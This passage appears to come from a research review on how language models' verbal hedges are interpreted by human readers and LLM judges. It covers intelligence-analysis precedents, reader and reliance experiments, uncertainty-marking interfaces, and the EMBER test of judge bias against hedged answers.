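In a second stage, another language model replaces the numbers with hedges from a fixed table and edits the text to read naturally. Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Because the table ties each hedge to a range of confidence, the hedges have a consistent order, which is rare when models choose the words themselves. Developers can also change the hedging style without retraining the model.

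Perfect faithfulness can make a ranking worse, because a model that repeats a mistake in every sample would have to state 100% confidence in it. In the trivia test described earlier, DeepSeek Flash's AUROC would have fallen from 0.956 to 0.765 if its stated confidence had matched its sampling agreement exactly.

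## How people and automated judges read hedges

Training can make a model's hedges match its confidence more closely, but this helps readers only if they rank the hedges in the same order as the model does. People generally agree on the order when the phrases differ widely, such as "I am sure" and "I am not sure". They agree much less about what probability each phrase implies. In experiments with language models, better wording has changed people's beliefs more reliably than it has improved their decisions.

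### What people mean by "probable"

Intelligence officials interpreted the same hedge differently decades before chatbots existed. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls that he and other American officials warned in 1951 of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but the colleagues who had agreed on the wording had meant odds ranging from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. He proposed fixed numbers for a few phrases, such as about 93% for "almost certain" and 75% for "probable", but the proposal did not prevail.

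The essay opens with an officer describing aerial photographs. The officer states as fact that a new airfield exists, adds that it is "almost certainly" military, and calls it "possible" that the other side will extend it. A listener can rank these claims by confidence without knowing any numbers. Some phrases are harder to rank. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

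In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (1986), Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues represented probabilities as areas on a spinner and asked people how well phrases such as "doubtful" and "probable" described them. The answers differed greatly between people, but each person's answers were stable. In *Consistency in Interpretation of Probabilistic Phrases* (1985), Budescu and Wallsten had found that each person ranked the phrases in much the same order over time, but that the order differed between people. A writer therefore can't assume that all readers rank "likely" and "probable" in the same order.

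The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines its probability phrases numerically. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu et al., 2014) tested how readers in 24 countries understood sentences from the panel's reports. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to each phrase brought readers' interpretations closer to the definitions and helped them tell the phrases apart.

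Shifting every phrase towards 50% preserves the order but brings neighbouring phrases closer together. A developer could also print numbers next to a model's hedges, provided the numbers are right. A reader who ranks hedges consistently still needs the model's hedges to have a stable order, and Liu and Cohan found that the order of most models' hedges changes between tasks.

### What readers infer from a model's explanations

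*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered four-option exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the models' confidence by token confidence for the exam questions and by self-verification for the trivia.

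In the main experiments, 301 people in the United States each read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each one was right. They never saw the model's confidence. Of these people, 122 read the model's usual explanations. The other 179 read altered explanations, in which the model followed instructions to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some of the altered explanations were long, some were short, and some gave no reasons.

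The last column of the table shows the results when the wording matched the model's confidence. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC:

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers, usual explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

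With the usual explanations, readers' confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones only a little better than chance, although the models' own confidence did so fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in AUROC between readers and model the discrimination gap, and the difference in ECE the calibration gap. For GPT-3.5, matching the wording to the model's confidence reduced the discrimination gap from 0.162 to 0.057 and the calibration gap from 0.160 to 0.046. For GPT-4o mini, it brought the readers' ECE below the model's own.

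The choice of questions may explain part of the readers' overconfidence. The researchers selected questions from all levels of model confidence, so difficult ones were more common than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, but 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. A reader who expected the model's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. The selection can't explain the discrimination gap, because the models' own confidence ranked the same answers much better than the readers' confidence did.

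Readers were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw only a bare phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. But the longer explanations didn't make readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrase. If a model tends to write more about difficult questions, the extra length could make readers more confident in the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

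Participants agreed only moderately about the nine combinations of wording and length. The average ratings that pairs of participants gave to each combination had a correlation of about 0.55 for the two sets of exam questions and 0.34 for trivia. On average, however, participants in all three experiments rated "sure" highest, "somewhat sure" next and "not sure" lowest, as expected.

### Why matching the wording helped

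Most participants knew too little about the subjects to judge the answers themselves, and the usual explanations sounded convincing whether the answer was right or wrong. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at spotting GPT-3.5's errors. The models' token probabilities contained information about which answers were right, but participants couldn't see them. Wording matched to the model's confidence conveyed a coarse version of that information, with three levels instead of a continuous score. Participants put the three levels in the right order, so their ranking of the answers moved closer to the model's.

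No participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The wording was unrelated to confidence, so an explanation could sound sure even when the model gave its answer a low probability. The researchers simulated a better model afterwards by discarding the ratings where the wording didn't match the confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was at most 0.65, "somewhat sure" ones when it was above 0.65 and up to 0.75, and "sure" ones when it was above 0.75.

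They chose these cutoffs to give good results on the same ratings, which somewhat overstates the benefit. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an AUROC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203, still better than the 0.589 and 0.264 with the usual explanations. On the other hand, the participants had read many misleading hedges, and people who use a consistently honest model might learn to attend more closely to its wording. In another experiment with 81 people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their usual explanations to sound more or less sure. Matching the wording to confidence again improved the ranking, with AUROCs of 0.678 and 0.689.

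Better judgments about the model did not lead to better answers. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording didn't improve their accuracy either. Knowing which answers to doubt is more useful to people who can look up the correct answer or ask an expert.

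All three models are now old, so the size of the gaps may have changed. But Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's default answers still contained uninformative wording in 2025.

### How hedges affect reliance

A hedge can also make people less likely to accept an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but…"), participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. They seemed to improve because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but…") had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. That alone doesn't prove that the two wordings differ, because weaker effects are harder to detect.

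Zhou and colleagues, who studied how preference training discourages hedging, also tested how people act on hedges. In their game, an AI agent called Marvin answered questions about little-known capital cities, and participants could either rely on its answer or choose to look up the answer later.

In the simplest version, 25 people saw only the opening words of each reply, such as "I think it's…", without the name of a city. They relied on about 90% of the openings that stressed certainty and about 90% of the plain ones, so they took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. They looked up the answer for about 90% of the hedged openings. Some participants relied on phrases between certainty and doubt, and others did not. Readers therefore seem to agree on a clear distinction between hedged and unhedged claims, which is also the distinction that models' own hedges support best.

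Three more groups of 25 participants played 50 rounds with feedback. Relying on a right answer earned one point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up earned nothing. In the first group, Marvin always sounded certain when it was right and hedged when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, participants relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

For the second group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with certainty during the first 20 rounds. Participants relied on 73% of these mistakes. They also relied on hedged answers more often than people whose Marvin had not been overconfident (9% against 3%), although every hedged answer was wrong. Their decisions were right 76% of the time in the unreliable rounds and 86% in the later ones, when Marvin's wording was reliable again.

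The third group's Marvin hedged five right answers instead. These players did worse at first, with 66% of their decisions right, but recovered to 98%. The scoring can't explain why overconfidence did more lasting damage, because looking up a right answer and relying on a wrong one both leave a player one point short of the best choice. The researchers removed the worst-scoring fifth of the players to exclude careless ones, so ordinary users may learn more slowly than these results suggest.

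According to *Rel-A.I* (2024), people rely more on a model when a question involves calculation and when the model seems more competent. A reader might therefore accept a hedged calculation but look up a historical claim with the same hedge. Even if a model used hedges the same way in every subject, readers might not rank its claims across subjects as intended.

### Marking doubt inside an answer

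An interface can show doubt without changing the text. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of doing this with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using replies from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could click on the model's links or search the web before deciding.

All participants saw the same reply text, but each quarter of them saw a different display. One group saw no marking. Another saw a bar with a single uncertainty score that the model had given for its whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the model's reasoning, with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. The last group saw words highlighted in red, with a darker shade for words that had been less probable when the model wrote them.

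| Marking | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Marking each word raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the model was right or wrong, so the gain on the half of the questions it got right offset the loss on the half it got wrong. Some participants said the red words showed them where to check, while others found them distracting. Marking the whole answer or each step made people less confident in their own answers, but none of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

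Participants who saw a score for each reasoning step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no marking. They also clicked on fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may treat such scores as a substitute for checking the facts.

Their results also allow a more favorable reading, that much of the checking participants skipped may have been unnecessary. With step-level marking, participants searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong but only 16% of those it got right. The unmarked group showed no significant difference between the two. But more selective searching didn't lead to more correct answers, perhaps because the questions were hard to settle even with a search engine. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

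The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the word display used token probabilities and colors, while the others used stated confidence with a bar or a diagram. The researchers kept the model's overconfident scores because real products would show them too, but better scores might have had different effects. Token probabilities also reflect the choice of wording, which doesn't help someone looking for a medical error.

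### Helping readers choose what to check

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interface for long answers that lists the most doubtful passages in order. Each of the 18 participants had to check AI-written texts before passing them to a teammate, and could make only five checks per text. The texts were biographies or explanations of events or scientific topics.

Each person used two interfaces, with a different text for each. The simpler one labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. U-Lens highlighted and ranked specific words, sentences and passages, with notes on what might be wrong and how to check it. Both used the same statistical model, which estimates from token probabilities whether a piece of text is correct. U-Lens also used a language model to find passages that seemed to contradict themselves or each other.

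Participants spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages without errors when they used the labels, and 0.13 when they used U-Lens. (These averages can't include all 18 participants, since 18 times 1.75 is not a whole number, but they would fit 16.) The task took 29 minutes with the labels and 22 with U-Lens, and participants found it less demanding with U-Lens. They judged 72.5% of the checked passages correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not statistically significant.

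Ties probably explain some of the advantage. Participants said the labels often marked too many sentences, so they had to choose five themselves. With a ranked list, they can take the top five. But U-Lens also marked smaller pieces of text and explained the possible error, so the study doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

The list also affected how people read the text. Thirteen participants said it drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. Six worried that moving between marked passages broke up the text or made them overlook errors elsewhere. One said they would never check a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. A list like this can therefore keep readers from looking for mistakes that the model states confidently.

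### Do readers respond to differences or to overall tone?

None of these experiments separates how readers use differences in confidence between claims from how they react to the overall tone. A test could give one group a bold version of an answer and another group a cautious version, like the two answers about *Fight Club* at the beginning. If readers use the claims' relative confidence, both groups should first check the film's budget, the least certain claim in either version. If they react to the tone, the group with the cautious version should check more claims or trust all of them less. Moving the same number of hedges to different claims would then show how much relative confidence contributes.

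To collect human ratings of hedges, Tao and colleagues had a language model write 50 versions of the same answer, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to a refusal to reply.

In the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, each participant who read altered explanations saw a balanced mix of sure and unsure wording, so the overall tone was about the same for everyone. Their ratings still varied with the wording, which shows that readers notice differences between answers. The experiments don't show what would happen if every answer from a model sounded cautious.

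Zhou and colleagues' game gives a clue about tone. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, which would mean ten of the first 20. In the overconfident version, all ten right answers and five of the wrong ones then sounded certain. In the underconfident version, all ten wrong answers and five of the right ones were hedged. In both versions, the wording has an AUROC of 0.75, and a player who relied on every confident answer and no hedged ones would have decided correctly in 15 of the 20 rounds.

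The players still behaved differently. Those with the overconfident Marvin did about as well as this simple strategy at first (76%), but kept making mistakes after Marvin's wording had become reliable. Those with the underconfident Marvin did worse at first (66%), but almost perfectly later. Two signals that rank answers equally well can therefore lead to different decisions, depending on whether the model sounds too confident or too cautious. Each group had only 25 people, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

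### How language models grade hedged answers

Developers often use a language model to judge other models' answers, because having people read them all is too slow and expensive. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test called EMBER, which measures how hedges affect such judges. The test contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, each with a plain version, a hedged version and a version that stresses certainty. The hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right. The judge received a reference answer, so it could compare the facts and ignore the tone.

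The table shows how often five judges accepted answers that GPT-4 had written:

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain / hedged | Wrong answers accepted: plain / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% / 47.8% | 53.2% / 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% / 91.8% | 32.1% / 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% / 77.4% | 14.7% / 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% / 88.5% | 8.3% / 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 73.7% | 17.9% / 11.4% |

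Four of the five judges accepted hedged answers less often than plain ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. The fifth, GPT-4 Turbo, accepted them slightly more often. Larger models were generally less affected, but GPT-4o rejected 26% of the hedged right answers, compared with 7% of the plain ones.

People hardly showed this bias. Nine annotators, three per version, graded 100 of the answers. They were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and on those that stressed certainty, and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. This is consistent with the experiments in which hedges changed people's behavior, since those participants had to decide without a reference answer.

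### When a judge compares two answers

The closest thing to a test of differences against overall tone used judges instead of human readers. In another part of EMBER, a judge chose between a right and a wrong response to the same instruction. There were 823 such pairs, and hedges could appear in both responses, in one or in neither. These are the shares of pairs in which the judge chose the right response:

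| Judge | Neither hedged | Both hedged | Only the wrong one hedged | Only the right one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 78.9% | 94.1% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 87.2% | 95.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 81.0% | 90.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 91.4% | 94.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 93.1% | 96.2% | 88.3% |

Hedging both responses changed accuracy by less than four percentage points for every judge. Hedging only one had a much larger effect in most cases, and Llama 3 8B chose the right response less than half the time when only that response was hedged. A difference in hedging between the two responses therefore influenced these judges' comparisons much more than the overall tone did. Hedging both responses still changed Llama 3 8B's choice in 22% of pairs, but the changes for the better and for the worse nearly cancelled out.

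Some sensitivity to hedges is reasonable when a judge has no reference answer. If models usually hedge more when they are wrong, a hedge is evidence of an error, and a judge that can't tell which response is right should prefer the one without it. The hedges in EMBER carried no such information, so the test penalizes a habit that could be useful elsewhere. But a judge can also be far too sensitive to hedges. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's responses reduced this to 22.8%.

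A developer who uses these judges to pick models or training data would select against honest doubt, much as human annotators' slight bias does in preference training. Changing the judges' instructions helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so anyone using a newer one should repeat the test before relying on it.

### How a biased judge can make bad hedges look good

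The bias also matters when an overseer uses a judge to test whether a model's hedges are informative. Suppose a model gives 200 right and 200 wrong answers and hedges a random half of each. The hedges are unrelated to correctness, so their true AUROC is 0.50.

If Llama 3 8B grades these answers at the rates in the first table, it accepts about 148 unhedged and 61 hedged answers and rejects about 52 unhedged and 139 hedged ones. Measured against these grades, the hedges have an AUROC of 0.72, even though the model placed them at random. With GPT-4o as the judge, the AUROC would be 0.56. The overseer would conclude that the model tends to hedge when it is wrong, but the result comes only from the judge rejecting hedged answers more often.

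Removing the hedges before the judge sees the answers avoids most of this problem. The overseer can then compare the grades with the original wording. People should still grade a sample, because removing a hedge can change a claim. For example, deleting "may" from "The drug may cause headaches" presents a possible side effect as an established one.
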